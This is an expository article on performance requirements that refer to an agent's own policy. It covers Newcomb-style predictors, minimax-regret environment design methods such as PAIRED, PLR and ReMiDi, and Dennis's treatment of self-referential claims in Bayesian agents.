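# Performance requirements that refer to an agent's own policy, and the predictors used to state them

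## What it means for a requirement to refer to the agent's own policy

A performance requirement states how well a learning agent should do and under what conditions. Most requirements describe the conditions without mentioning the agent, such as beating a particular chess program or keeping a room at twenty degrees. Others refer to the agent's own behaviour. A designer may ask for good results in whatever circumstances are worst for the way the agent acts, or may warn the agent that it will fail a certain task. These requirements are self-referential because their content depends on the behaviour that has to satisfy them. To state them exactly, researchers add a predictor to the environment, a component that takes the agent's way of acting as an input. The best-known predictor comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969, and the idea has since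 spread to machine learning theory.

### Agents, policies and worlds

An agent is anything that chooses actions and gets results back. In each cycle of the usual formal model, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The reward is a number that the agent should make large over the long run. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by the rewards it collects.

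A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after each history. A deterministic policy gives a single action, while a randomised policy gives probabilities for several actions, and the agent's action is drawn at random from these. If the agent chooses only once, the only history is the empty one, so a policy is just one action or one set of probabilities, and authors often call it a strategy. In longer problems, much of a policy is never observed. For example, a chess player's policy includes her replies to openings that no opponent will ever play against her.

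For the environment, Dennis (2023), in *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims*, starts from a set of unknown parameters, a set of actions, and a utility function u(a, θ), the payoff when the agent takes action a and the parameters have the value θ. A world is a probability distribution over the parameters. If the only unknown is how a coin has landed, "heads with probability 0.7" is a world. The expected value of a policy π in a world w is the average payoff, weighted by both sets of odds:

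U(π, w) = Σ π(a) · w(θ) · u(a, θ), summed over all actions a and all parameter values θ.

An ordinary requirement fixes the environment w and is met by the policy with the highest U(π, w). A designer who does not know the environment can set a stronger requirement. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) seeks one policy that earns a high long-term reward in many environments. This is still an ordinary requirement, because the designer can list the environments before considering any policy.

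In ordinary problems, an agent gains nothing by randomising. U(π, w) is a weighted average of what each action would earn in w, and an average cannot exceed its largest term, so some deterministic policy does at least as well. The same holds over many cycles, which is why *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* omits randomised policies.

### Requirements that mention the policy

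If an agent is required to "do well in the world that is worst for your policy", that world can't be specified before the policy is known, because a different policy may have a different worst world. For example, a chess player who thrives in open positions is most vulnerable to opponents who close the position, but if she changes her style, different opponents become dangerous.

"You will fail if you attempt this" is a subtler case. Dennis imagines a driver whose car has broken down on the way to an important event and who wrongly expects to be able to repair it. A friend tells the driver, "You will be unable to fix the engine." The sentence is true of this driver but may be false of a trained mechanic in front of the same car, so it does not describe the engine alone. What it implies about the engine depends on the repair the driver has in mind. If the driver plans to change the spark plug,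 the spark plug is probably not the fault. Dennis calls such statements self-referential claims.

A requirement to do well where reward depends on what the agent would have done also refers to the agent's own policy. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda et al., 2021) considers environments that can simulate the agent and base their outputs on its hypothetical behaviour. For example, an environment might run a copy of the agent on an invented history in which it finds a lost wallet, and reward the real agent according to whether the copy hands the wallet in, even if the real agent never finds one.

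An environment responds to the policy if two agents with different policies can have the same history, take the same next action, and still face different odds for what follows. The wallet environment does this, since it can pay one agent and not the other. An ordinary environment gives both agents the same odds, because those odds depend only on the history and the action.

Something similar happens on real roads. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues describe a trial in which a self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and a more aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style the car has picked, so they treat it the same every day. Careful driving presumably comes out ahead because fewer accidents outweigh longer journeys. The manufacturer then deploys many cars that always drive carefully. Drivers learn that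 these cars rarely take risks, and cut them off, which makes journeys much longer and removes part of the safety gain. The trial missed this effect because it measured careful driving on individual days, not a policy of always driving carefully. Bell and colleagues use the name Newcomblike decision processes for environments whose rewards and next states can depend directly on the policy.

### The predictor as a map from policies to worlds

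We can describe all these cases with a predictor, which is a map P that assigns a world P(π) to each policy π. An agent that adopts π faces the world P(π) and gets the result U(π, P(π)), so the policy affects the result through both its actions and the world it faces. An ordinary environment is the special case in which P gives the same world for every policy. For the worst-case demand, P(π) is a world w that minimizes U(π, w). The remark about the engine only partly specifies P. For each repair the driver might try, it rules out the worlds in which that repair is likely to work but allows any others. In problems with many cycles, P(π) may depend on what π would do after any history, including histories that never occur.

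Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, and the game is a function from button presses to pixels. Emmy is part of the environment she acts on, which may also contain copies of her or trustworthy predictions of her. Demski and Garrabrant count environments with such copies or predictions among the open problems of decision theory. A predictor is a compromise between the two cases. The agent still stands outside the environment and acts through a fixed channel, but a second channel carries its policy into the environment. This keeps the mathematics manageable but leaves unexplained how anything in the environment came to have the policy.

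### Two running examples

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asks the reader to imagine a being whose power to predict the reader's choices is beyond serious doubt. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 or nothing. The reader may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The being has already made its prediction, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected one-boxing.

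| | Being expected one-boxing | Being expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Player takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about this choice. Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects. The contents of the boxes are settled before the player moves, and two-boxing pays 1,000 more in either column of the table, so the causal reasoner takes both. Evidential decision theory judges an action by the outcome one should expect after learning that one has taken it. If the being is right 99 per cent of the time, a one-boxer should expect 990,000 and a two-boxer 11,000, so the evidential reasoner leaves the clear box. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an online reference entry, summarizes both arguments: people who one-box tend to walk away rich, but leaving a box on the table cannot change what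 is in the other one. In terms of the map P, causal reasoning compares policies with the world held fixed, while evidential reasoning lets the world vary with the policy.

The other example, "guess the bit", comes from Dennis and is smaller. The unknown parameter is a single bit. The agent guesses its value and gets a payoff of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The problem becomes self-referential when a hostile predictor sets the bit to whichever value gives the agent's policy the lower expected payoff. Let p be the probability that the agent guesses 0. If p is above one half, the predictor sets the bit to 1 and the agent's expected payoff is 1 − p. If p is below one half, the predictor sets the bit to 0 and the expected payoff is p. The value of the policy is therefore the smaller of p and 1 − p. Both deterministic policies have value 0. The best policy is to toss a fair coin,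 which has value one half.

So the rule that randomising gains nothing fails here. It relied on an average over actions in one fixed world, but in U(π, P(π)) the world changes when the action probabilities change. Bell and colleagues show the same with Death in Damascus, an older puzzle in which Death predicts which of two cities the traveller will be in and waits there. In their version, the only optimal policy is to choose each city with equal probability.

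### What the predictor can read

The figure of one half depends on the hostile predictor seeing only the agent's action probabilities. If it also sees the agent's random bits, it can set the bit against the actual guess every time, so every policy earns 0.

Newcomb's problem is less sensitive to whether the predictor knows only the player's probabilities or foresees the draw. Suppose the player one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor reads p and fills the opaque box with the same probability. The player's expected payoff is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. The formula is the same if the predictor foresees the draw, and only the spread of outcomes differs. A player who tosses a fair coin against the predictor that reads p sometimes leaves with 1,001,000 and sometimes with nothing, and neither can happen if the predictor foresees the toss.

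A predictor that reads odds also needs a rule for turning them into a prediction, and under some rules no policy is optimal. Suppose it fills the box whenever p is above one half. As the player lowers p towards one half, the million stays certain and the chance of also getting the extra thousand rises to nearly half. The expected payoff approaches 1,000,500 but never reaches it, so the player can always do better by lowering p a little further. Bell and colleagues warn that this can happen when the environment responds to the policy in jumps, and they work mainly with environments that respond continuously.

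Bell and colleagues point out that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the being predicts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the player has no randomness that the being cannot foresee. (In some versions, the being leaves the box empty if it expects the player to toss a coin.) The puzzle is then an ordinary decision problem, because the odds of finding the million depend only on the action taken. They think a version in which the being predicts the odds of each action is more realistic for AI systems, which can at least act pseudo-randomly, while anyone with the source code can work out the distribution they draw from. How much that person can predict depends on whether they also have the seed, the number that starts the pseudo-random generator. A language model's weights fix the odds of each next word, but someone who has both the weights and the seed can compute the word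 itself, so the model is deterministic to that person.

Access to the program gives the environment information that access to the policy does not, because two programs can act identically after every history and still differ in their text. An environment that rewarded only one of them would be responding to something besides the policy. But access to the program may not give the environment the policy's exact probabilities, since extracting them can be infeasible. Bell and colleagues note that the environment can always estimate them by running the program many times and counting how often it takes each action. The estimate will be slightly off, but using it makes the outcome depend continuously on the policy, which rules out jumps like the one at one half.

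Past behaviour is the weakest source. If the predictor has access only to what this agent has done so far, its output is a function of the history, and strictly speaking the environment is an ordinary one. Suppose "guess the bit" is played over many rounds, with the bit always set to the guess the agent has made less often. An agent that knows this can win each round, ties aside, by making the rarer guess, without randomising. But if the agent keeps the same odds in every round, the frequencies of its guesses settle close to those odds over a long run, and the environment behaves much like one that depends directly on the policy. The drivers in the self-driving example are in a similar position, but they also learn from other cars of the same type and from reading about them.

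Predictors can also make mistakes. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a predictor with an accuracy α between ½ and 1. If the policy one-boxes with probability p, the predictor predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). This equals p at α = 1, and ½ at α = ½ regardless of the policy. With the paper's prizes of 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the clear one, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff once α exceeds 0.55, the point where (2α − 1) times the large prize equals the small one. With prizes of 1,000,000 and 1,000, the threshold drops to 0.5005, which is barely better than chance.

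### The predictor as a way of stating a requirement

Often nobody believes the predictor exists. Dennis argues for worst-case requirements with a chess example. A designer who wants a strong chess agent could describe an opponent for it to beat, but any opponent that is simple to describe will play imperfectly, and an agent can beat that opponent without playing well. The requirement "Do well against the opponent who is worst for you" is short, and a policy that meets it will do well against any player. The designer isn't claiming that this opponent exists. The drivers who cut off timid cars, however, are real, and what they know about the cars' policy is an empirical question.

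When the predictor is only a device for stating the requirement, whoever writes the requirement chooses what the predictor can see, and may choose badly. For example, if the hostile predictor in "guess the bit" sees the random draw, every policy earns 0, so the requirement gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another.

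## Choosing the environment according to the policy

Reinforcement learning agents often train in simulation, and a designer has to decide what the simulation contains. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that will pick objects out of a bin in a warehouse. Its designer can describe the bin and the objects but may not know how the objects will usually lie. The paper proposes unsupervised environment design, in which the designer leaves such features open and a program sets them to suit the agent's current behaviour. This program is a predictor in the sense used so far.

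### Three decision rules as environment policies

The designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls in a maze or extra forces on a robot's joints. A setting gives a value to every parameter, and these values may change from one time step to the next. Dennis calls the map P above an "environment policy", written Λ, and the worlds are now distributions over settings. A policy's score is again its result in the world assigned to it, V(π) = U(π, Λ(π)).

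Different choices of Λ reproduce different rules for deciding under ignorance, when the settings have no given probabilities. Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats all settings as equally likely, so Λ returns the uniform distribution for every policy. Machine learning researchers call this domain randomisation. Under Abraham Wald's maximin rule, Λ(π) is the setting in which π earns least. Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule compares each policy with the best policy for each setting, and picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

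These rules can disagree completely. Suppose an agent chooses between a risky action, which yields 10 in a good world and 0 in a bad one, and a safe action, which always yields 1. If the agent takes the risky action with probability q and the world is good with probability g, the expected payoff is 10qg + (1 − q).

With a uniform prior, g is one half and the payoff is 1 + 4q, which is highest at q = 1. Under maximin, the predictor returns the bad world, so the payoff is 1 − q, which is highest at q = 0. Under minimax regret, the agent falls short of the best action by 9(1 − q) in the good world and by q in the bad one. The larger shortfall is smallest when the two are equal, at q = 0.9.

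| Rule | q | Payoff in good world | Payoff in bad world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Maximin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Minimax regret | 0.9 | 9.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Dennis favours minimax regret for tasks with a clear line between success and failure. If the gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread of rewards within either class, and some policy succeeds in every setting where success is possible, then minimax regret selects such a policy. This is because such a policy has regret smaller than the gap, while a policy that fails in a solvable setting has regret at least as large as the gap.

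Maximin has no such guarantee. If one policy earns 0 in each of two settings, and another earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second, maximin picks the one that earns 0. It gives up certain success in the first setting to avoid losing one point in the second, where no policy succeeds.

Uniform choice can go wrong too. Dennis describes five settings and six policies. One policy earns 75 in every setting, which counts as success. Each of the other five earns 100 in four settings and fails with 0 in the remaining one, which is different for each policy. These five policies each average 80, so maximizing the average under uniform choice selects one of them over the policy that always succeeds.

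This example also shows that the guarantee for minimax regret depends on excluding randomised policies. An agent that picks one of the five gambles at random averages 80 in every setting, so its regret is 20, compared with 25 for the steady policy. If the designer allows randomised policies, minimax regret ranks this agent, which fails one time in five, above the steady policy.

### A predictor for minimax regret

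The obvious environment policy for minimax regret, which returns the setting where π has the most regret, in general gives the wrong ranking. Suppose policy A earns 100 in a setting where policy B earns 120, and 10 in a setting where B earns 0. A's largest regret is 20 and B's is 10, so B ranks higher under minimax regret. But A earns 100 in its highest-regret setting and B earns 0 in its own, so A ranks higher under V.

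Dennis corrects for this by giving each policy that is a serious candidate a baseline, which is a distribution over settings in which the policy earns C, the same amount for every candidate. The environment policy Λ then shifts probability between this baseline and the setting where the policy's regret is largest. Λ makes that setting more likely if the policy earns less than C there, and less likely if it earns more. Let v be the policy's payoff in that setting minus C, and let r be its largest regret, scaled down so that the probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Giving the setting an extra weight of −r/v changes the score by −r, so V(π) = C − r, which is highest for the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

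A simpler map has the same effect in the risky/safe problem. The predictor makes the world good with probability 1 when q is at most 0.9, and with probability 9/(10q) when q is higher. The expected payoff is 1 + 9q, which equals 10 − 9(1 − q), for q up to 0.9, and 10 − q above that. In both ranges it equals 10 minus the agent's largest regret, so the best choice is q = 0.9, with an expected payoff of 9.1.

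### Whether the device is empty

Environment policies can encode far more than these three rules. One policy totally dominates another if its worst payoff across all settings is higher than the other's best. Dennis proves that, in a finite problem, some environment policy reproduces a given ranking of the deterministic policies if and only if the ranking places every totally dominated policy below the one that dominates it and treats policies with the same guaranteed payoff as equal.

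The proof builds Λ from the ranking. Λ can give a policy any score between its lowest and highest payoffs by mixing the policy's best and worst settings. The proof assigns scores from the lowest-ranked policy upwards, choosing each score to be above those already assigned and below the best payoff of every policy still to come. With finitely many policies, such a score always exists.

The conditions need a small correction. Suppose one policy always earns 5 and another earns 0 or 5 depending on the setting. Ranking the second policy above the first violates neither condition, but no environment policy can give the second a score above 5. The theorem must therefore also exclude rankings in which the higher-ranked policy's best payoff equals the lower-ranked policy's worst.

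Dennis knows of no seriously considered decision rule that violates total domination, so almost any objective can be stated as performance against some environment policy. The claim that an agent does well against *some* environment policy is therefore nearly empty. The proof starts with a ranking of policies and constructs Λ from it, so Λ gives no reason to accept the ranking. The minimax-regret map has the same weakness, because writing it down requires knowing the largest regret of every policy.

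Even so, a Λ that depends on the policy can represent some choices that no fixed distribution can. In the example with six policies, minimax regret over deterministic policies chooses the steady policy. No fixed distribution over the settings favours that policy, because under any such distribution the expected payoffs of the five gambles average 80, so at least one gamble has an expected payoff of 80 or more.

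A stricter test, which excludes much more, is to hold fixed the world that Λ assigns to the chosen policy and check whether another policy would earn more in it. The map for the risky/safe problem fails this test. At q = 0.9 it makes the world good for certain, and in that world q = 1 would earn 10 instead of 9.1. The policy q = 1 passes, because its world is good with probability 0.9 and the risky action is better there. But it scores only 9, so the agent that maximises V rejects it. Decision theorists call a policy that passes this kind of test ratifiable.

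An adversary that maximises regret leads to the same policy, but this time the policy is a best response to its world. The agent chooses q, the adversary independently chooses g, and the adversary's payoff is the agent's regret. In equilibrium, q is 0.9 and g is 0.1. Both of the agent's actions then have an expected payoff of 1, so the agent cannot gain by changing q. The agent's regret is 0.9 in either world, so the adversary cannot gain by changing g. However, the agent's expected payoff in this equilibrium is 1 rather than 9.1.

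The equilibrium matters here because the agent would have no optimal policy if the adversary's responses were used as the environment policy. For q just below 0.9, the adversary's best response is the good world, and the score rises towards 9.1 as q approaches 0.9. At q = 0.9, if the adversary plays its equilibrium odds, the score drops to 1. The same problem occurs with the Newcomb predictor that responds in jumps.

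Dennis concludes that environment design is in effect equivalent to reading claims about a policy as if the world stays fixed while the agent considers alternatives. That description fits training against an adversary in equilibrium, but the generality theorem does not require equilibrium, and the map that scores 9.1 violates that condition.

### PAIRED

Exact regret is usually out of reach, because computing it requires the best policy for every setting. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three neural networks together. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to use, the antagonist is a rival that plays in the same environments, and the adversary builds those environments. Each round of training has four steps:

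1. The adversary generates a setting.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in it.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to raise this number, and the protagonist to lower it.

The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, since both agents fail in it. It is rewarded for mazes that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. If faster solutions get a higher return, the antagonist's return is higher in easier mazes, so the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes to get any reward.

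At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its policy alone. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the antagonist and the adversary also cannot gain by changing their policies together, the protagonist's equilibrium policy minimises worst-case regret. The antagonist and the adversary can then be treated as a single player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist, so the result follows from the minimax theorem.

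The risky/safe problem shows why the extra assumption matters. Suppose both agents play safe and the adversary picks the bad world. An agent that switched to the risky action would lose 1, and the adversary would gain nothing by switching to the good world, where both agents would still earn 1, so this is a Nash equilibrium with an estimated regret of zero. But if the antagonist switched to the risky action and the adversary switched to the good world together, the regret would rise to 9. Without coordination, the protagonist can get stuck at q = 0, which has the largest true regret of any policy.

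For uncoordinated equilibria, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every setting. This guarantee is weak if the antagonist performs poorly. Dennis and colleagues also assume an equilibrium in their theorems, and they acknowledge that training several agents together may not converge.

Their main experiment used mazes on a 15 by 15 grid. The outer wall left 169 free tiles, on which the adversary placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks. The agents saw only a 5 by 5 window. For comparison, Dennis and colleagues trained agents on randomly placed blocks and against a minimax adversary, which had no antagonist and simply lowered the protagonist's reward. Only PAIRED kept lengthening the shortest path to the goal during training, and its protagonists learned to solve longer mazes than agents trained by the other methods.

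The agents were then tested in hand-designed mazes that none had trained on, with ten trials for each of five training runs. In the maze named Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40 per cent of trials, minimax agents in 10 per cent and agents trained on random blocks in none. In another, named Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 per cent (nine of 50 trials) and the other two groups in none. PAIRED agents clearly ranked first, but nine successes is a small number, and they still failed most trials in both mazes.

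The other experiment used the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The adversary applied extra torques to the robot's joints. The limit on these torques rose from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength over 300 training iterations. The minimax adversary could then make the task unsolvable, and the robot's reward fell to zero for the rest of training, whereas the PAIRED adversary had to leave the task feasible. When Dennis and colleagues varied the robot's mass and the friction, PAIRED agents were more robust than minimax agents.

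Other experiments in the thesis show that the method is sensitive to details. Dennis replaced the fixed antagonist with the best performer in a changing group, which makes coordination with the adversary impossible. The agents solved less complex mazes and transferred less well, though still better than the minimax and random baselines. This somewhat supports the coordination assumption, but the change also altered how the program estimated regret. In another variant, the adversary chose what to put on each tile of the grid, one at a time. The paths its agents solved were about 2 steps long, compared with about 15 for the standard version. Dennis suspects that an untrained adversary of this type builds mostly impossible mazes, which give it no regret signal to learn from.

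### Replacing the antagonist with a score

PAIRED dates from 2020, and much later work keeps its objective but drops its antagonist. *PACE* (2026) presents Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) as a response to the inefficiency of training an antagonist. PLR randomly generates settings, called levels, scores each one by how the agent performs on it, and stores the high scorers for further training. A successor, ACCEL, also creates new levels by randomly changing high-scoring ones. However, *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that a few modifications, including bonuses that keep the networks' choices varied, make PAIRED, with its learned adversary, perform comparably to PLR and ACCEL on mazes, car racing and a two-legged walker.

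Without an antagonist, a program has to estimate regret from the agent's own experience. *TRACED* (2025) describes the two usual estimates. Positive value loss measures how far results exceed the agent's forecasts and ignores results that fall short of them. Maximum Monte Carlo uses the highest return the agent has obtained so far on a level in place of the best possible return, and subtracts the agent's forecast.

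Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether these estimates behave as the theory requires. Using an agent trained with PLR on a simulated robot navigation task, they collected 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. They compared each level's score with its "learnability", p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is highest for levels the agent solves half the time and zero for levels it always or never solves. Maximum Monte Carlo correlated slightly with success rate but not with learnability. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but so noisily that PLR would often select levels the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent's forecasts cause these problems, because a robot with a limited view of its surroundings can't predict well how it will do.

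In effect, these programs implement a different environment policy from the one in the theorem. The minimax-regret guarantee requires an adversary that finds the levels with the highest true regret, so it doesn't apply to one that keeps returning to solved levels.

Rutherford and colleagues also tested an ideal version, which used only levels known to be solvable and scored them by the agent's failure rate, 1 − p. On such levels, this score corresponds closely to true regret. The resulting agents matched those trained with Sampling for Learnability, their own method, which selects levels by p(1 − p). Both did better than agents trained with PLR, ACCEL or random levels on the levels where each agent performed worst. But the ideal version requires knowing in advance which levels are solvable. Without this restriction, impossible levels received top scores and performance was poor. The experiment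 therefore supports regret as an objective and indicates that the failure comes from the way regret is estimated.

Sampling for Learnability applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. It also relies on random generation, which is unlikely to produce useful levels when the space of levels is vast. Preferring levels that the agent solves about half the time does not guarantee a bound on worst-case regret.

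Recent work uses both learnability and minimax regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts the learnability score based on Rutherford's findings. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) keeps the minimax-regret game and looks for better estimates of regret. The game guarantees that an agent at equilibrium can solve every solvable level if rewards separate success from failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the objective to agents that learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere.

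### When exact regret is the problem

Maximising regret can stop an agent from learning even when regret is estimated accurately. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent that may face ordinary mazes or T-shaped ones. In a T-maze, the goal is in the left or the right arm, and the agent can't tell which. It earns 1 for the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one, so the best it can do is guess, which gives a regret of 1 wherever the goal is. Regret on the ordinary mazes is never more than 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret will therefore generate only T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and the agent may never learn to solve an ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

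The resulting agent still meets the requirement, because minimax regret limits only the largest regret. In another experiment, the agent has to pull the right one of 64 levers. When the answer is visible, it earns 1 for the right lever and −1 for a wrong one. When the answer is hidden, both amounts are ten times larger, and random guessing has a regret of about 19.7. Regret with a visible answer can't exceed 2, so an agent that ignores the answer and pulls levers at random still has a minimax-regret policy. PLR with exact regret scores produced this kind of agent. It succeeded about 1 time in 64 when the answer was hidden, which is unavoidable, but it also failed when the answer was visible.

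Beukman and colleagues propose applying the rule repeatedly. Once training has found a minimax-regret policy, their method fixes the agent's behaviour after every history that can occur in the levels the adversary used. A new adversary then chooses from the remaining levels, where the agent may change only what it does after other histories. This repeats until no levels are left. They prove that each round keeps the original bound and never raises the largest regret on the remaining levels. With their algorithm ReMiDi, the agent pulled the correct lever every time it could see the answer. In a simulated walking task, where the adversary could also choose levels that reward an unobservable arbitrary action, a four-legged robot scored 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with PLR.

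They designed these tests to provoke stagnation, and they note that it hasn't been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, where one policy can often do well on all levels. Inaccurate regret estimates may also have hidden it, because they keep training from concentrating on levels where regret can't be reduced. Stagnation can also do less harm than expected. When the adversary could blindfold the agent, PLR trained almost entirely on blindfolded levels, yet the agent still solved many ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi requires knowing which histories each level can produce, and its guarantee holds only if every round reaches equilibrium.

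### Other players and language models

The free parameters can include other agents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that selects levels and opponents in pairs because an opponent that is weak in one level may be strong in another. At equilibrium, the trained agent again has a minimax-regret policy.

Researchers now apply the same ideas to language models. The 2026 survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* discusses PAIRED and ACCEL among the methods that adjust training tasks to an agent's ability. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the environments and the policies, which compete in a zero-sum game. *COvolve* still describes the adversary as a map Λ(π) from policies to levels.

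*SPADE* (2026) trains a reasoning agent against an environment designer that is rewarded for the agent's regret, which the program measures using hints. Its main theorem is that the agent has zero regret in every environment at every pure Nash equilibrium. If the agent had regret in some environment, the designer could earn more reward by choosing it. But the theorem's assumptions guarantee that a single policy is optimal in every environment. When such a policy exists, "be optimal everywhere" is an ordinary requirement that can be stated without a predictor, and the environment designer's role is to find environments where the agent still falls short. T-mazes with hidden goals don't meet this condition. Neither does the risky/safe problem, where the best action depends on the world and no policy has a maximum regret below 0.9.

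## Telling an agent how well its own policy will do

Training an agent against a program that builds environments can make it meet a self-referential requirement, but this method doesn't suit an agent that plans from stated beliefs. A standard Bayesian agent of this kind starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the ways the world might be, and picks the policy with the highest expected value. Dennis proposes that a designer give such an agent a self-referential requirement by telling it how well its policy will do, and he works out what the agent should then believe.

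### Why a designer would make such a claim

If a designer tells a Bayesian agent a fact about the world, such as that falling objects accelerate at between 9 and 10 metres per second per second, the agent drops every hypothesis inconsistent with it. The designer can't simply tell the agent that it will lose money on the stock market, because the agent works out its prospects from its beliefs about the market and from the trades it plans. The designer can change the agent's estimate of its prospects only by changing its beliefs about the market.

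It is hard to explain honestly to a trading agent why it won't beat the market. If the designer explains why one trading scheme will fail, the agent moves on to another. Dennis points out that some traders with better knowledge consistently beat the market, so the designer can't truthfully say that markets are efficient and nobody can beat them. The accurate statement is that an agent with this agent's knowledge and skill won't beat the market, and that statement already refers to the agent. Dennis would let the designer assert that conclusion without explaining it and leave the agent to work out what is wrong with its model of the market.

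When an agent's model implies that a plan will work, the agent ordinarily concludes that it will. But if the agent has good reason to think the plan will fail, it can in effect reason backwards and conclude that the model is wrong.

Dennis suggests several uses. An agent that has failed in its last 100 attempts to trade could believe that it will fail again, even if it doesn't know why. A designer worried about safety might give an agent the belief that it is probably wrong when it ignores a direct command, or that it has probably picked the wrong goal wherever its training left the goal ambiguous. He offers these as research directions, since someone would still have to build a system that acts well on such beliefs.

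### Claims and beliefs

A self-referential claim is a set F of pairs (π, w), where π is a policy and w is a world. Asserting F means asserting that the agent's policy and the true world form one of these pairs. In "guess the bit", the claim "you will guess wrong" contains the pairs (guess 0, bit is 1) and (guess 1, bit is 0). A predictor P assigns exactly one world to each policy, but a claim may allow many worlds for a policy, or none. The claim "the world is one of the worst for your policy" expresses the maximin requirement.

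When an agent is told how well its policy will do, the claim is about the policy it adopts after hearing the claim. A friend who tells a driver "you will be unable to fix the engine" means that the driver's next plan will fail, even if it differs from the one the driver had before.

To accept such claims, the agent needs beliefs that can vary with its policy. Dennis represents them as a function B that gives one distribution over worlds for each policy. B(w | π) is the probability of the world w on the supposition that the agent adopts π. The agent then picks the policy with the highest value of

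Σ B(w | π) · U(π, w), summed over all worlds w.

For an ordinary Bayesian agent, B(w | π) is the same for every π.

An agent can be uncertain both about which world it is in and about the unknown parameters, because each world is a distribution over those parameters. For example, one agent may be certain that a coin is fair, while another thinks it has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both give even odds to heads. But if each plans to bet on heads and hears that its bet has at most a 50 per cent chance of winning, the first agent learns nothing, while the second concludes that the coin has two tails.

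### Two readings of one claim

An agent that compares policies has to consider some that it will reject. A claim is clear about the policy the agent adopts, but not about what would have been true of the others. Dennis distinguishes two ways to specify this. In the formulas below, F(π, w) is 1 if the pair (π, w) is in the claim and 0 otherwise.

On the agent-referential reading, the claim holds of whichever policy the agent considers. For each policy π, the agent discards the worlds that don't fit π and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1:

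B′(w | π) = B(w | π) · F(π, w) / Σ B(v | π) · F(π, v), where the sum runs over all worlds v.

On the strategy-referential reading, the claim holds only of the policy π* that the agent in fact adopts. When the agent considers some other policy, it still keeps the worlds that fit π*:

B′(w | π) = B(w | π) · F(π*, w) / Σ B(v | π) · F(π*, v).

The formulas differ only in whether π or π* appears inside F, but this makes the strategy-referential definition circular, because the agent chooses π* based on B′ and B′ depends on π*. A solution is a fixed point, in which the belief fits the policy and the policy is a best response to the belief. Dennis proves that such a fixed point exists for a broad class of claims. The agent-referential formula is not circular, so he recommends it in practice wherever both readings lead to the same behaviour.

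The two readings make the same predictions about what actually happens, because their formulas coincide when π is π*. Observing the agent's results therefore can't show which reading is correct. The readings differ only in what they predict would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, but the agent's choice depends on those predictions.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Dennis uses these payoffs for the agent:

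| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The agent then learns that its opponent will play the same strategy as it does. If the agent cooperates with probability p and its opponent with probability q, the agent's expected payoff is 1 − p + 2q. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and its opponent's cooperation raises it by 2.

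On the agent-referential reading, q equals p for every policy the agent considers. The payoff is then 1 + p, which is highest at p = 1, so the agent cooperates and expects a payoff of 2.

On the strategy-referential reading, q stays at p*, the agent's actual probability of cooperating. The payoff is then 1 − p + 2p*, which is highest at p = 0 for any p*. The only fixed point is therefore p* = 0, where the agent defects and expects a payoff of 1.

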